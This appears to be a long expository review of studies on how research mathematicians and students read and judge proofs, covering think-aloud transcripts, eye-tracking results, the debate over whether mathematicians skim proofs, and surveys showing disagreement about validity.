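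The proof had just assumed that n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, but Mathematician D tested line 2 on 8, which leaves remainder 0. This did no harm, because line 2 only needs n not to be a square. If D had picked 9, which the proof also excludes, the pairing would have given 1 + 9 = 10, while the divisors 1, 3 and 9 add up to 13. The line would have looked false, although it is true for the numbers the proof covers.

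In six cases the reader looked for a counterexample and accepted the claim after failing to find one. Mathematician E did this with a proof that 2ⁿ divides 3ⁿ − 1 only when n is 1, 2 or 4. The proof begins by writing n as 2ᵏm, where m is odd, and Mathematician E wondered whether every positive integer has this form. Powers of 2 do, with m = 1, and so do odd numbers, with k = 0. Mathematician E then tried 6, mistakenly factorised it as 2³ × 3 instead of 2 × 3, and decided that the claim sounded reasonable.

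This search was fairly systematic. Mathematician E explained afterwards that because the claim involved powers of 2, E tried those first, then other numbers, which turned out to be odd, and then even numbers that are not powers of 2. These three groups cover every positive integer. The claim also had a simple proof, because any positive integer can be divided by 2 repeatedly until the result is odd. But E never said this, and accepted the claim after trying a handful of numbers and making an arithmetic slip.

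The remaining two cases involved only one example each. Later in the same proof, Mathematician E came to the claim that if a is even, then 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8. E tried a = 2, got 3² + 1 = 10, which leaves remainder 2, and said it seemed fine. The general claim is true, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, so every even power of 3 does too, and adding 1 gives 2. The transcript doesn't show whether Mathematician E saw this. Weber suggests that readers in such cases may already have been more or less sure of the claim and used the example to confirm it.

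### The false step that nobody accepted

All eight mathematicians rejected the prime argument, even though Weber had introduced it as something a colleague might submit to a journal. They did not accept its false line 5, about the prime factors of numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. That line holds for 5, 13 and 17, so the habit of sometimes accepting a claim after a few examples, as they had done with true claims, looks dangerous here.

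That is reassuring, but the result covers only one false step, which is easy to refute. The counterexample 9 comes right after 5 among the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so a reader who tries them in order finds it almost immediately. Weber doesn't describe how the participants found the flaw. A false claim whose smallest counterexample is 1,001 would be a much better test of readers who rely on examples.

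These data also can't be used to work out how often examples mislead mathematicians, because line 5 was the only false step in the harder arguments. A reader who accepted any other step in them too easily was still right.

### Why a few examples were enough

Mathematicians would not accept an open conjecture just because they had failed to find a counterexample. Weber asks why they accepted individual steps of a proof for that reason, and offers two hypotheses.

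One possible explanation is that the reader could see how to turn the examples into a proof. In interviews, the education researcher Manya Raman found that some mathematicians become fully convinced by an informal argument once they see how to make it rigorous, without needing to do so. This fits Mathematician D well, because the example of 8 revealed the general reason, and writing it out for an arbitrary n would have been routine. It fits Mathematician H less well, since a list of remainders does not by itself suggest why the pattern continues.

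Weber's other hypothesis is that the readers may have wanted only enough confidence in a step to accept it and read on, rather than certainty. Matthew Inglis and two colleagues had watched mathematicians decide whether statements in number theory were true, and found that the mathematicians used examples to become highly confident without treating the question as settled. Weber's hypothesis would explain why one case was sometimes enough, as it was for Mathematician E.

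The two hypotheses have different consequences for gaps. A reader who sees how the missing proof would go has filled the gap, at least in outline, but one who settles for high confidence has left it open. In Fallis's terms, neither that reader nor, perhaps, the author would have traversed the gap, and the final verdict of "valid" would not show this. Small doubts can also add up. If a reader were 98 per cent sure of each of twenty independent steps, the chance that all twenty were right would be only about two in three.

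Weber did not ask the participants how certain they were, so the study cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. Both could be true, for different readers or different lines.

Some of their later comments make it plausible that they were not always aiming for certainty. All eight said that they read proofs for more than correctness, and three said that they were often less concerned with whether a proof was valid than with the ideas behind it. Mathematician E, one of the three, called checking for validity "subordinate" to gaining insight. But E was talking about reading proofs in general, and in the experiment Weber had specifically asked the mathematicians to judge validity.

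The subject matter probably played a part too. Mathematician H said that examples are easier to use in number theory than in topology, and that they would not normally rely on them. But H also said that in an unfamiliar field such as number theory they had to check every step logically, because they did not trust their intuition there. This is hard to reconcile with accepting the line about squares because of five examples.

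### The five-line proof and what a class already knows

The mathematicians disagreed substantially about only one argument. Five called the five-line proof invalid, two called it valid, and one could not say. All eight noticed that the step from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" uses Euclid's lemma, and nobody doubted the lemma. They didn't know whether the student was allowed to use it.

Mathematician A tried to work out from the exercise whether the class had already seen the lemma. If it had, A reasoned, it would be silly to set a problem that followed from the lemma so easily. So the class had probably not seen it, and the student had made an unjustified leap. Mathematician A judged the proof invalid, but added that it could be salvaged and was not the worst of the student arguments.

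Mathematician D said that the proof was correct and valid, but that students could not use the lemma if they had not yet proved it. Mathematician F said that the proof would be fine if Weber had written it, but that if a student had written it, the answer would depend on whether the student had seen the theorem. F therefore declined to give a verdict.

These three mathematicians gave three different verdicts, but they mostly agreed that the proof is valid if the class may use Euclid's lemma and invalid otherwise. Mathematician A guessed that the class could not use it, Mathematician D mostly answered for mathematicians in general, and Mathematician F refused to guess. If Weber had told them what the course had covered, much of the disagreement might have disappeared, though he did not test this.

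Another participant, Mathematician B, accepted the logic of the proof but thought the student should have said that the step works because 3 is prime, or should have referred to a theorem. This objection concerns how much a proof should state, and knowing the syllabus would not fully resolve it.

Research mathematicians face the same question, but they usually know more about their audience. Thurston recalled learning from seminars, papers and conversations which results an author in the field could use without proof. The eight participants, by contrast, knew far more mathematics than the students did, but only one had ever taught a course of this kind, so most had little idea what the students were allowed to assume.

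The table of verdicts misleadingly makes the students look slightly better than the mathematicians. Six of the eight students and five of the eight mathematicians finally agreed with Selden and Selden that the five-line argument was not a proof. One of those students tried to expand the argument on paper, could not get from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n", and tentatively rejected it for that reason. Another rejected it, saying they did not understand the reasoning. These two students noticed the gap because they could not fill it, whereas the mathematicians filled it at once and then asked whether the student who wrote the argument had been entitled to leave it.

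So knowing more mathematics made it easier to fill the gap, but not to decide whether the argument was a proof. This also means a reader can correctly judge whether an argument is a proof without knowing whether the missing step is true.

### What talking aloud leaves out

The transcripts contain only what the participants said, and some checking happens without words. Selden and Selden (2000), in *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought*, describe how a reader may recognise a familiar situation and judge whether the author has handled it properly, while attending mainly to something else. For instance, when a proof begins "Let x be a number", x should not already stand for something else. A practised reader may notice a violation of this rule without looking for one. Weber acknowledges that the think-aloud method cannot capture such reasoning.

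Another limitation is that no participant spent more than twenty minutes on any argument, whereas a mathematician who needs to be sure of a proof may return to it over several weeks. Four of the eight got stuck on an assertion in the proof about perfect numbers, a valid published argument. Three of them gave no verdict, and the fourth called the proof "probably valid" but wanted more time. With another day, they might have lost interest, or they might have built more sub-proofs and relied less on examples.

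The 225 occasions are good evidence that research mathematicians sometimes accept a step in these ways, but they don't reliably show how often. The data come from only eight people, all fairly young and at one university. Everyone read the perfect-number proof and the prime argument, but few got further, so many of the explanations concern the same few lines. Examples might have made up a much smaller share of the explanations if those lines had been about topology. Weber and Mejia-Ramos reused the transcripts in 2011, alongside new interviews with nine mathematicians, so their account of how mathematicians read is not fully independent of this one.

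The biggest uncertainty concerns the 122 cases, out of 225, in which the reader accepted an assertion without comment. Some of these assertions were trivial, and experts could probably see that they were true as soon as they read them. Others may have fitted a rule that the reader had used hundreds of times, as Hamami's account would suggest. But Selden and Selden point out that real assent can be so brief that the reader hardly notices it, so a transcript cannot show whether the reader checked one of these steps or just kept reading.

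## Eye movements, and what mathematicians say they do

Eye-movement recordings can contain traces of silent checking that does not appear in a transcript, such as a look back at an earlier line before the reader goes on. Inglis and Alcock made such recordings for a study published in 2012, the first to compare directly how research mathematicians and beginning undergraduates read proofs.

They had two worries about relying on what people say. One was that talking might change how people read. It takes up attention that the reader could have given to the proof, and psychologists have found that it does particular harm when a task depends on unconscious thought. On the other hand, students who learn most from science textbooks tend to explain the text to themselves as they go, so thinking aloud may have made Weber's mathematicians more careful than usual. The other worry was that the reports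 might be inaccurate, because people leave out what they did without noticing and sometimes describe mental steps that never happened.

### What a recording of gaze contains

When people look at a still page, their eyes pause, usually for 150 to 500 milliseconds, and then jump very quickly to the next place. The pauses are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. Readers take in information only during fixations, so the fixations, listed in order, give the path of the reader's gaze.

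Researchers who use eye movements to infer what people are thinking assume that people mostly attend to what they are looking at. Good evidence supports this assumption for demanding tasks. In a 1973 experiment, John Gould asked people to memorise a list of letters and then check the letters on a display against it. They looked at each letter for longer when the memorised list was longer, as one would expect if they were comparing the letter with every item in memory.

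Gaze is only loosely linked to attention, since someone can stare out of a window while planning their next paragraph. Gaze also doesn't show why a reader looked at a line or whether they understood it. A reader who looks back from line 5 to line 4 may have found the reason for line 5, failed to find it, or forgotten what a symbol meant. Inglis and Alcock therefore used eye movements mainly to test ideas from interviews and think-aloud studies.

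### Thirty readers and six arguments

The participants were 12 mathematicians who were active researchers and 18 first-year undergraduates, all from Loughborough University in England. The undergraduates had done well at school and had taken two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra. Each participant read alone, at their own pace, from a screen with hidden cameras beneath it. Once they had decided about an argument, they pressed a button that made it disappear, and then had to choose "valid" or "invalid".

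They started with the four student arguments about multiples of 3 that Weber's participants had also judged. After a break, they moved on to the prime argument and the logarithm argument, which obtains the integral of 1/x as a limit of the power rule. The experimenter presented these two as submissions to a popular mathematics journal.

| Argument | Mathematicians: valid | Mathematicians: invalid | Undergraduates: valid | Undergraduates: invalid |
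|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-even argument | 0 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Two-case proof | 7 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Five-line proof | 5 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Converse argument | 0 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Logarithm argument | 6 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Prime argument | 0 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The odd-even, converse and prime arguments contain clear mistakes. Every mathematician rejected all three, while the undergraduates accepted them 28 times out of 54, about as often as if they had guessed. Weber's eight mathematicians had also rejected all three, so the two studies together give 60 rejections out of 60. This is strong evidence about how mathematicians judge these three arguments, but much weaker evidence about how they judge false steps in general, because all three are short and their mistakes are easy to demonstrate.

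The mathematicians split almost evenly over the other three. Selden and Selden had labelled the two-case proof "The Real Thing", but five of the twelve mathematicians rejected it. The disagreement may have looked sharper than it was because the mathematicians could not answer "unsure". Mathematician F, who declined to give Weber a verdict on the five-line proof, would have had to give one in the Loughborough study.

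### Words and formulae

Selden and Selden suspected that students concentrate on notation and calculation and neglect the logic of an argument. To test this, Inglis and Alcock measured how long each participant looked at formulae, which they defined as anything typeset as mathematics. Undergraduates spent 55 per cent of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45 per cent for mathematicians.

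Formulae took up a larger share of the undergraduates' time mainly because the mathematicians spent longer on the words. The total time on formulae was similar, at 370 seconds for the undergraduates and 349 for the mathematicians over all six arguments. The undergraduates may still have found formulae harder to read, since their fixations on them were longer, averaging 433 milliseconds against the mathematicians' 343.

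Most of the logic of a proof is in its words. On the screen, line 4 of the five-line proof consisted of the word "Thus" and a formula stating that 3 divides n. The formula is true, but there is a gap in the inference marked by "Thus". Inglis and Alcock suggest that the undergraduates spent less effort on how the statements were connected, though difficulty with the formulae may also have contributed.

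### Going back a line

The mathematicians also moved between lines more often, averaging 78.8 between-line saccades per argument, compared with 53.3 for the undergraduates. They made slightly more saccades overall, but between-line saccades were also a larger share of their total, at 23 per cent compared with 18. Most of the extra movement was between neighbouring lines, and the groups did not differ reliably in jumps of two lines or more.

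Inglis and Alcock thought the mathematicians might be looking for warrants. A reader who doesn't see why a new line follows might look back at the line above and then return. If this explains why mathematicians look back more than undergraduates, the difference should appear mainly at steps that need a warrant.

They checked this in the prime argument, where they classified six of the eight steps from one line to the next as needing a warrant. The step to the definition in line 3 was one of the two that didn't. They counted how often each reader's gaze went from a line to the one above and back. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a step needed a warrant than where it didn't, and the undergraduates 5.0 more times.

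Inglis and Alcock take this as support for their idea, and it fits the other results well. The mathematicians may have been better at noticing that a reason was missing, or both groups may have noticed but the undergraduates put less effort into finding the reason. The undergraduates went back more at the steps that needed warrants, which suggests that they noticed at least some of the gaps.

But the counts appear to be totals, and six steps need warrants while only two don't. Someone who went back twice at every step would have totals of 12 and 4, a difference of 8. Someone who went back four times at every step would have totals of 24 and 8, a difference of 16. So mathematicians could produce the same pattern just by going back more often at every step. Comparing averages per step would be fairer. The result is also only just statistically significant (p = .046) and comes from a single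 argument.

Readers may also go back for reasons unrelated to warrants, such as losing their place. Inglis and Alcock treat these movements as noise, which is reasonable only if they are about equally common at both kinds of step. But a line that needs a warrant may also be harder to read, and people reread difficult sentences. Some of the mathematicians may also have gone back after finding the mistake in line 5, to make sure the argument depended on it.

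The measure also misses some searches for warrants, because it counts only returns to the line directly above. In the prime argument, the contradiction in line 9 is between lines 5 and 8, and line 7 uses the definition of a in line 3. A reader who checked line 7 or line 9 properly might have looked several lines up.

Inglis and Alcock compared two groups, so they didn't show that readers who go back more are better at finding mistakes. Some evidence that they are comes from computer science. *How Do We Read Formal Claims?* (Ahmad, Karas and colleagues, 2023) tracked the eyes of 34 computing students at the University of Michigan as they read proofs about algorithms. The proofs contained planted mistakes, such as starting an induction from the wrong case, and the students had to pick the right diagnosis from four options. On average they got only about a third right, not much better than guessing.

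The more successful students switched their attention more often between the panels on the screen, which showed the algorithm, theorem, proof, figure and possible answers. Looking at the proof for longer didn't seem to help. Students with more preparation in theory spent an average of 67 seconds on the text of each proof, compared with 46 for the others, but were no more accurate. The switches were between panels, not neighbouring lines, and they may have been a result of understanding the material rather than a cause. Still, the findings fit the idea that a reader has to connect statements to check a proof, and can look at each one for a long time without connecting them.

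### Zooming in and zooming out

So far, the eye movements fit zooming in, or checking line by line. But mathematicians often say they zoom out, which means checking whether the large parts of a proof fit together. Weber and Mejia-Ramos introduced both terms after interviewing nine prominent tenured mathematicians at a large American research university.

On their account, a reader who zooms in treats the proof as a chain of inferences and looks closely at the ones that seem doubtful. A reader who zooms out groups many lines into a few methods and asks whether those methods are enough to prove the theorem. In the prime argument, for example, a reader who zoomed out would see that the plan borrowed from Euclid looks promising, and could easily miss that line 5 is false.

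One of the nine, whom Weber and Mejia-Ramos call M5, said they don't always check how each step follows, even when refereeing, because they don't have time. M5 first considers whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author would need to show, then looks for the main idea. If the idea works, M5 expects the details probably will too. Another participant, M9, tries to see how the lemmas in a long proof fit together.

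Six of the nine mathematicians said they sometimes read published proofs to check them, although some of them may have been thinking of refereeing. M8 assumes that a proof in a journal is correct and reads it for the ideas. M4, by contrast, said they couldn't use a result without following its proof, even if somebody they greatly respected believed it. All nine said they read proofs for ideas they could use in their own research.

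Weber and Mejia-Ramos also argue that zooming out could explain why theorems in journals are usually true even though, by some estimates, half of published proofs contain logical errors. If mathematicians are better at judging a plan than at checking details, they could accept a proof with a faulty line and still be right about the theorem. The conjecture is reasonable, but the interviews can't establish it, and Weber and Mejia-Ramos call for other kinds of study.

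Several of the eight participants in Weber's earlier study had said more specifically that they read a proof through quickly to get the overall picture and then go back for the details. This claim is easier to test, and Weber told Inglis and Alcock that none of the think-aloud transcripts contained an example of such reading. Most of the eight looked at how an argument was set up before checking its lines, but they could do that without reading to the end.

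Someone who skims a proof first should reach the last line early. In the Loughborough recordings, the mathematicians first looked at the last line after an average of 50 per cent of their reading time, and the undergraduates after 66 per cent. The figures were almost the same for the two-case proof alone, even though a proof by contradiction with separate cases seems like one that readers would skim first. The typical mathematician apparently worked through an argument in order and then spent about as long rereading it.

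Inglis and Alcock offered three explanations for the mismatch. Weber's participants may have been describing how they read a proof to understand it rather than to check it. The six arguments may have been too short to need an overview. Or the mathematicians may have been mistaken about their own habits, as experts often are. For example, people who sort day-old chicks by sex are right more than 98 per cent of the time but can't explain how they do it. One of the Loughborough mathematicians said afterwards that she typically scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so in the study.

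### The dispute about skimming

Weber and Mejia-Ramos replied in 2013 that averages can hide different ways of reading. A mathematician who reached the last line after 10 per cent of their time on three arguments and 90 per cent on three others would average 50 per cent, although they might have skimmed the first three. Weber and Mejia-Ramos looked at individual readings and concluded that half of the mathematicians had read through the logarithm argument within the first 30 per cent of their time on it.

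Inglis and Alcock, in *Skimming*, agreed that averages can hide variation, but objected that one early glance at the last line doesn't show that the reader has read the lines before it. One mathematician's gaze landed on the last line of the logarithm argument after 0.6 per cent of the reading time and didn't return there until 51 per cent, and this person read more or less in order for the first 60 per cent. A blink or a head movement can produce a stray early fixation like this one. Strays can only make the first arrival at the last line seem earlier, so the true average would, if anything, be higher than 50 per cent, which makes skimming even less likely.

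Inglis and Alcock looked at the full path of each mathematician's gaze through the logarithm argument and judged that even the quickest real read-through took about 30 per cent of the time. Both sides agreed that it would be strange to call this skimming, so Inglis and Alcock seem to have the stronger case on this argument. But their reply didn't address whether mathematicians skim only longer or more complicated proofs, and they accepted that this was still open.

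Inglis and Alcock (2018) tested this possibility with real research papers in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*. They asked ten mathematicians at a British university to choose a paper they planned to read but hadn't started. The papers ranged from 4 to 53 pages. The participants read as if they were going to write a short review for MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, so their goal was to understand the paper rather than to check it. They had no time limit and took between 17 and 65 minutes.

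Inglis and Alcock smoothed out stray fixations and counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper in the first third of the time. None of the ten readings counted as a skim. Five people read more or less straight through, and three read in order and then reread parts. One had trouble with the introduction and never got far beyond it, and another spent much of the second half of the session looking away from the screen, apparently writing notes.

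The researchers also looked at how each person read the first self-contained argument in their paper, and again found no skimming. They judged by eye where the first real attempt to read the argument began, and dismissed many earlier fixations as random movements or as people flicking through the pages. Someone who counts a quick flick through the pages as skimming might disagree with that decision. Participants also had to move through the paper one page at a time, which makes looking ahead harder than it would be with a printed copy.

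These results seem to conflict with a survey in which 92 per cent of mathematicians agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a published proof before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock calculated that if 92 per cent of readings began with a skim, the chance of seeing no skims in ten readings would be about one in a hundred billion. But people can agree that something is not uncommon without doing it every time. If 92 per cent of mathematicians skimmed one proof in five, ten readings would include no skims about one time in eight. If they skimmed every other proof, this would happen about one time in 500. So the recordings are good evidence that mathematicians don't normally skim a proof first, but they may still do it now and then.

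Inglis and Alcock themselves raise another possibility, that mathematicians use "skim" for something much slower. A mathematician might think of a whole hour with a paper as a skim, and read it line by line only later, if at all. If so, the survey answers and the recordings could both be accurate, but mathematicians would often be accepting the details of a proof without having checked them, as M5 admitted doing.

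### Reading for different purposes

The 2018 recordings count against the idea that mathematicians skim proofs they want to understand but not proofs they have to check, since those participants were reading to understand. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) tested the effect of purpose more directly in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*. They asked experts and novices to read two proofs each, one to understand it and the other to decide whether it was valid. The instructions made a negligible difference to the readers' eye movements.

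This result is some evidence against the view that proof validation and proof comprehension are very different activities. Annie Selden, writing in Weber and Savić's *New Directions for Mathematics Education Research on Proving* (2025), maintains that they seem to need somewhat different, though overlapping, skills. That could be true even if the eye movements look alike, because readers may look at the same words in the same order whether they are trying to understand why a line follows from earlier ones or to decide whether it does.

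The difference may be whether readers who can't find a reason keep looking for one or start to suspect the proof. A recording could show two people repeatedly looking back from line 5 of the prime argument to line 4, but not which of them was about to reject the argument.

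## How far mathematicians agree on validity

Two mathematicians can follow every line of an argument and still disagree about whether it is valid. The twelve mathematicians at Loughborough split six to six over the logarithm argument, which is short, uses only elementary calculus and reaches a true conclusion. Many writers, however, have suggested that such disagreement hardly ever happens. Weber (2015), in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice*, collects several such statements, including Gian-Carlo Rota's remark that an argument is "either a proof, or it is gibberish".

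### The logarithm argument

The power rule gives the integral of xᵏ for every k except −1, where it would mean dividing by zero. The integral of x⁻¹ is ln x + c instead. The logarithm argument tries to get this answer from the power rule by letting k approach −1. Lightly reworded, it goes like this:

1. If k is not −1, then ∫ xᵏ dx = xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + c.
2. Changing the constant gives ∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c′.
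3. Let y = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), and let k approach −1.
4. Write m for k + 1. Then xᵐ = 1 + ym, so x = (1 + ym)^(1/m).
5. Write n for 1/m. Then x = (1 + y/n)ⁿ, which tends to eʸ as n tends to infinity, by properties of e.
6. As n tends to infinity, k tends to −1. So x tends to eʸ, and y tends to ln x.
7. So ∫ xᵏ dx tends to ln x + c′, and therefore ∫ x⁻¹ dx = ln x + c′.

The clever step is line 2. The fraction in line 1 grows without limit as k approaches −1 from above, but subtracting 1/(k + 1), which doesn't depend on x, gives a new fraction that stays bounded. For x = 2, the new fraction is about 0.7177 when k is −0.9, 0.6956 when k is −0.99 and 0.6934 when k is −0.999. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.6931, so the plan works. The argument still has several gaps, besides the minor one of not saying that x must be positive.

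One is in line 5, which treats y as a fixed number. For any fixed y, (1 + y/n)ⁿ tends to eʸ, but in this argument x is fixed and y changes with k, and therefore with n. The rule can fail when y changes. If y were equal to n, for example, (1 + y/n)ⁿ would be 2ⁿ, which falls further behind eⁿ as n grows. The rule does hold for the y in the argument because that y tends to a limit, but the author doesn't show this.

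To repair the step, take logarithms in line 4, which gives m ln x = ln(1 + ym). Now write u for ym. Since u = xᵐ − 1, it tends to 0 as m does, and if x is not 1,

y = ln x · u/ln(1 + u).

The fraction u/ln(1 + u) tends to 1 as u tends to 0, so y tends to ln x. If x is 1, then y is always 0, which is ln 1.

Line 7 has a different gap, because it passes a limit through an integral sign. The author has shown that the integrals of xᵏ approach ln x + c′, and concludes that this must be the integral of x⁻¹, the function that xᵏ approaches. That inference doesn't hold for all functions. For example, the area under the function that equals n between 0 and 1/n and 0 everywhere else is 1 for every n. But as n grows, the function's value at any fixed point eventually becomes 0 and stays there, so the limiting function has area 0.

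An estimate fills the gap for powers of x. The fraction y is the area under tᵏ between t = 1 and t = x. Suppose x is greater than 1 and k is slightly greater than −1. Then tᵏ − t⁻¹ = t⁻¹(tᵐ − 1), which is at most xᵐ − 1 when t is between 1 and x. The areas under tᵏ and t⁻¹ therefore differ by at most (x − 1)(xᵐ − 1), which tends to 0 as m does. A similar estimate works when x is between 0 and 1.

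The remaining gap is that the author never defines e or the logarithm. Many textbooks define ln x as the area under 1/t from 1 to x, which makes the theorem almost immediate and the other lines unnecessary. An author could instead define eʸ as the limit of (1 + y/n)ⁿ and the logarithm as its inverse. But when k is irrational, xᵏ is usually defined as e raised to the power k ln x, and the usual proof of the power rule for such k uses the theorem itself, that ln x has derivative 1/x, so line 1 might depend on line 7. The author could avoid this circularity by using only the values k = −1 + 1/n, where n is a whole number, because the power rule for fractions can be proved without logarithms.

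A reader who can make these repairs may not need the argument at all. Knowing the limit of u/ln(1 + u) amounts to knowing that the exponential function has slope 1 at 0, from which the reader can show that eʸ is its own derivative. So if x = eʸ, then dx/dy = x and dy/dx = 1/x, which proves the theorem in one line. Selden and Selden had a similar objection to the five-line proof.

Both objections that Inglis and Alcock quote are about what the author took for granted. One mathematician said that the usual order is to define the logarithm as an integral and get the exponential function from it. She expected the opposite order to work too, but couldn't tell which definitions the author was using. Another thought the argument was probably valid but worried about the assumptions "hidden under the hood". Neither quotation refers to the change in y in line 5. The property of e used there holds only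 for fixed y, so a strict reader could call line 5 a false step, though a more lenient reader could call it a true claim with a sentence missing.

### A larger study

Twelve people are too few to show how widespread such disagreement is. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. It was probably the logarithm argument from the Loughborough study, because that was the only calculus argument in that study and both of its researchers also worked on the larger one.

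The mathematicians again disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call the argument valid, and those who called it invalid were more confident in their judgement than those who called it valid. Most of those who had accepted the argument still called it valid after the researchers showed them a reason other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

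### Missed problems or different standards

Inglis and Alcock had already described two possible explanations for the disagreement. Some readers may have missed a problem that others noticed, or the readers may have had different standards, so that some accepted an omission that others did not.

These explanations predict different outcomes when the readers talk to each other. If one reader has missed a problem, the other can point it out, and they should soon agree. If they have different standards, they may agree about what is missing and still give different verdicts.

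The responses to the objection are the closest thing to such a conversation, and they suggest that the mathematicians were applying different standards. Someone who had merely overlooked a serious problem should have changed their mind on hearing about it, but most of those who had accepted the argument didn't.

But this evidence is limited, because people don't like to withdraw an answer they have just given, and readers who dispute a written objection get no reply. Readers who kept their verdict also hadn't necessarily noticed the problem beforehand. A mathematician might notice it only after reading the objection, see how to fix it and decide that "valid" was still right. That person would have missed a problem and also have a lenient standard. It would also help to show the repairs to people who had rejected the argument and ask whether the original now seemed valid.

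The difference in confidence is roughly what we would expect if some readers missed a flaw that others found. Readers who found a flaw can point to it, while those who found none may still wonder whether they missed one. But different standards could produce the same difference, if lenient readers know that many of their colleagues are stricter.

The difference between pure and applied mathematicians doesn't settle the question either. Applied mathematicians may often exchange limits and integrals without comment, and so see nothing wrong with doing it in line 7. Or pure mathematicians may have more practice at noticing when someone does it without justification.

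The five-line proof is better evidence that mathematicians don't disagree only because some of them miss problems, since all eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed its gap and still gave different verdicts. But some of that disagreement may have come from different guesses about what the class already knew rather than from different standards. Inglis and Alcock allow for both explanations when they suggest that validity may depend on the reader and the social context.

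Mathematicians can also disagree about whether poor writing makes a proof invalid. One of those who rejected the two-case proof said that the student had most of the ingredients for a proof but hadn't put them in the right order or explained what they were doing. A colleague could agree with all of this and still call the proof valid.

So the mathematicians in these small studies probably disagreed more because they applied different standards, including different assumptions about the audience, than because some of them missed problems. That may not be true of research papers, which give an expert more places to miss something than a short argument does. Several seminar groups, for example, studied Voevodsky's 1992–93 paper without noticing its mistake.

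Even if the readers did have different standards, an objective standard could still exist. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, argued that the data do not support the conclusion that none exists, although they reveal a major weakness in Azzouni's case. One reason to agree with Giaquinto is that a survey records what people accept, and people can apply an objective standard badly or disagree about what it requires. The data weaken Azzouni's case because, if mathematicians agree less than Azzouni thought, there is less agreement for derivations to explain.

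### Where the consensus is strong

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were proofs. Two were typical textbook proofs, one relied on a picture, one used a computer, and one gave only empirical evidence. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, report that 62 per cent accepted the computer-assisted argument and 39 per cent the visual one. More than 98 per cent accepted each textbook proof, and more than 98 per cent rejected the empirical argument.

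Figures of 62 and 39 per cent mean that two mathematicians picked at random would disagree about each of these arguments nearly half the time, which is close to the maximum for a yes-or-no vote. The participants considered the computer-assisted and visual arguments atypical, knew that many other mathematicians might not share their judgement, and saw their own verdicts as depending on context.

Weber had presented a similar survey of 108 mathematicians in 2015. Its empirical argument was a student's attempt to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. The student squared 1, 3 and 5, got odd numbers each time, and was convinced that the pattern would continue. Its computer-assisted argument came from the *American Mathematical Monthly* and proved a formula for π as an infinite sum. The proof was a command for the program Mathematica to calculate the sum, so a reader has to trust the program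 or find another proof.

Weber told participants in the 2015 survey not to focus on correctness. They could assume that every statement was true and every calculation was right, and they knew where each proof had appeared. This was a sensible way to learn which kinds of reasoning mathematicians allow, but it removed most of the work of validating a proof. The prime argument uses standard reasoning and fails because one of its statements is false, so a survey with these instructions could not show whether anybody would notice the false statement.

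Weber and Czocher also say that the consensus they found is about typical proofs that use standard methods of inference. Their finding doesn't contradict the larger study of the calculus argument, because mathematicians may all agree that a proof can use limits and still disagree about whether the author has to justify moving a limit past an integral sign.

Weber explains the pattern by treating proof as what the linguist George Lakoff calls a cluster concept. Lakoff's example is the word "mother". A typical mother gave birth to the child, is genetically related to it and brings it up, but people also use the word when only some of these are true. Similarly, a typical proof convinces its readers, proceeds by deduction, and leaves only gaps that a reader can fill, among other things. We would expect mathematicians to agree that an argument with all the usual features is a proof, and to disagree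 about an argument with only some of them. The Mathematica command falls short on one of these features, because readers can't easily fill its gaps by deduction.

Even for ordinary proofs, mathematicians don't assume they could fill every gap. Weber asked the participants in 2015 to imagine hearing from a respected colleague that somebody called Smith had proved a conjecture in their own field. On average, they gave themselves a 78 per cent chance of being able to fill any gap in Smith's proof. Only 13 per cent were sure they could, and about as many put the chance at 50 per cent or less.

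### Agreement about the idea of proof

Mathematicians can disagree about particular arguments even if they have much the same idea of what a proof is. Davies and colleagues asked 130 undergraduates and 45 mathematicians to explain what mathematicians mean by proof in no more than 40 words. They then used comparative judgement, in which experts see two answers at a time and choose the better one, so nobody has to decide in advance what a good answer should contain.

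A statistical model turns the choices into scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers have scores a and b, the chance that a judge prefers the answer with score a is

eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that is one point ahead wins about 73 per cent of the time. The software finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

Twenty-nine mathematicians made 1,941 comparisons of the 175 answers. To measure their agreement, Davies and colleagues repeatedly split the judges into two random groups and compared the scores calculated from each group's judgements. The typical correlation was 0.68, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It was only 0.39 for ten judges who had not studied mathematics after the age of 16, so the mathematicians were responding to more than good prose. The researchers concluded that mathematicians broadly agree on what people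 should say about proof.

This kind of agreement is quite weak as a basis for deciding whether a proof is valid. Two mathematicians could both prefer an answer that describes proof as a chain of logical steps but disagree about whether line 5 of the logarithm argument is one acceptable step or a jump over several. The judges also took a median of only 10.6 seconds per comparison, so they were probably giving first impressions.

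### Ratings and comparisons

Mathematicians also disagree about the qualities of a proof when its validity isn't in question. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians, including 47 PhD students, to rate a proof from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of especially elegant proofs. The theorem says that if finitely many points in the plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof considers every line through at least two of the points and chooses the closest pair of a line and a point not on it. If that line contained three of the points, they would give an even closer pair, so it contains exactly two.

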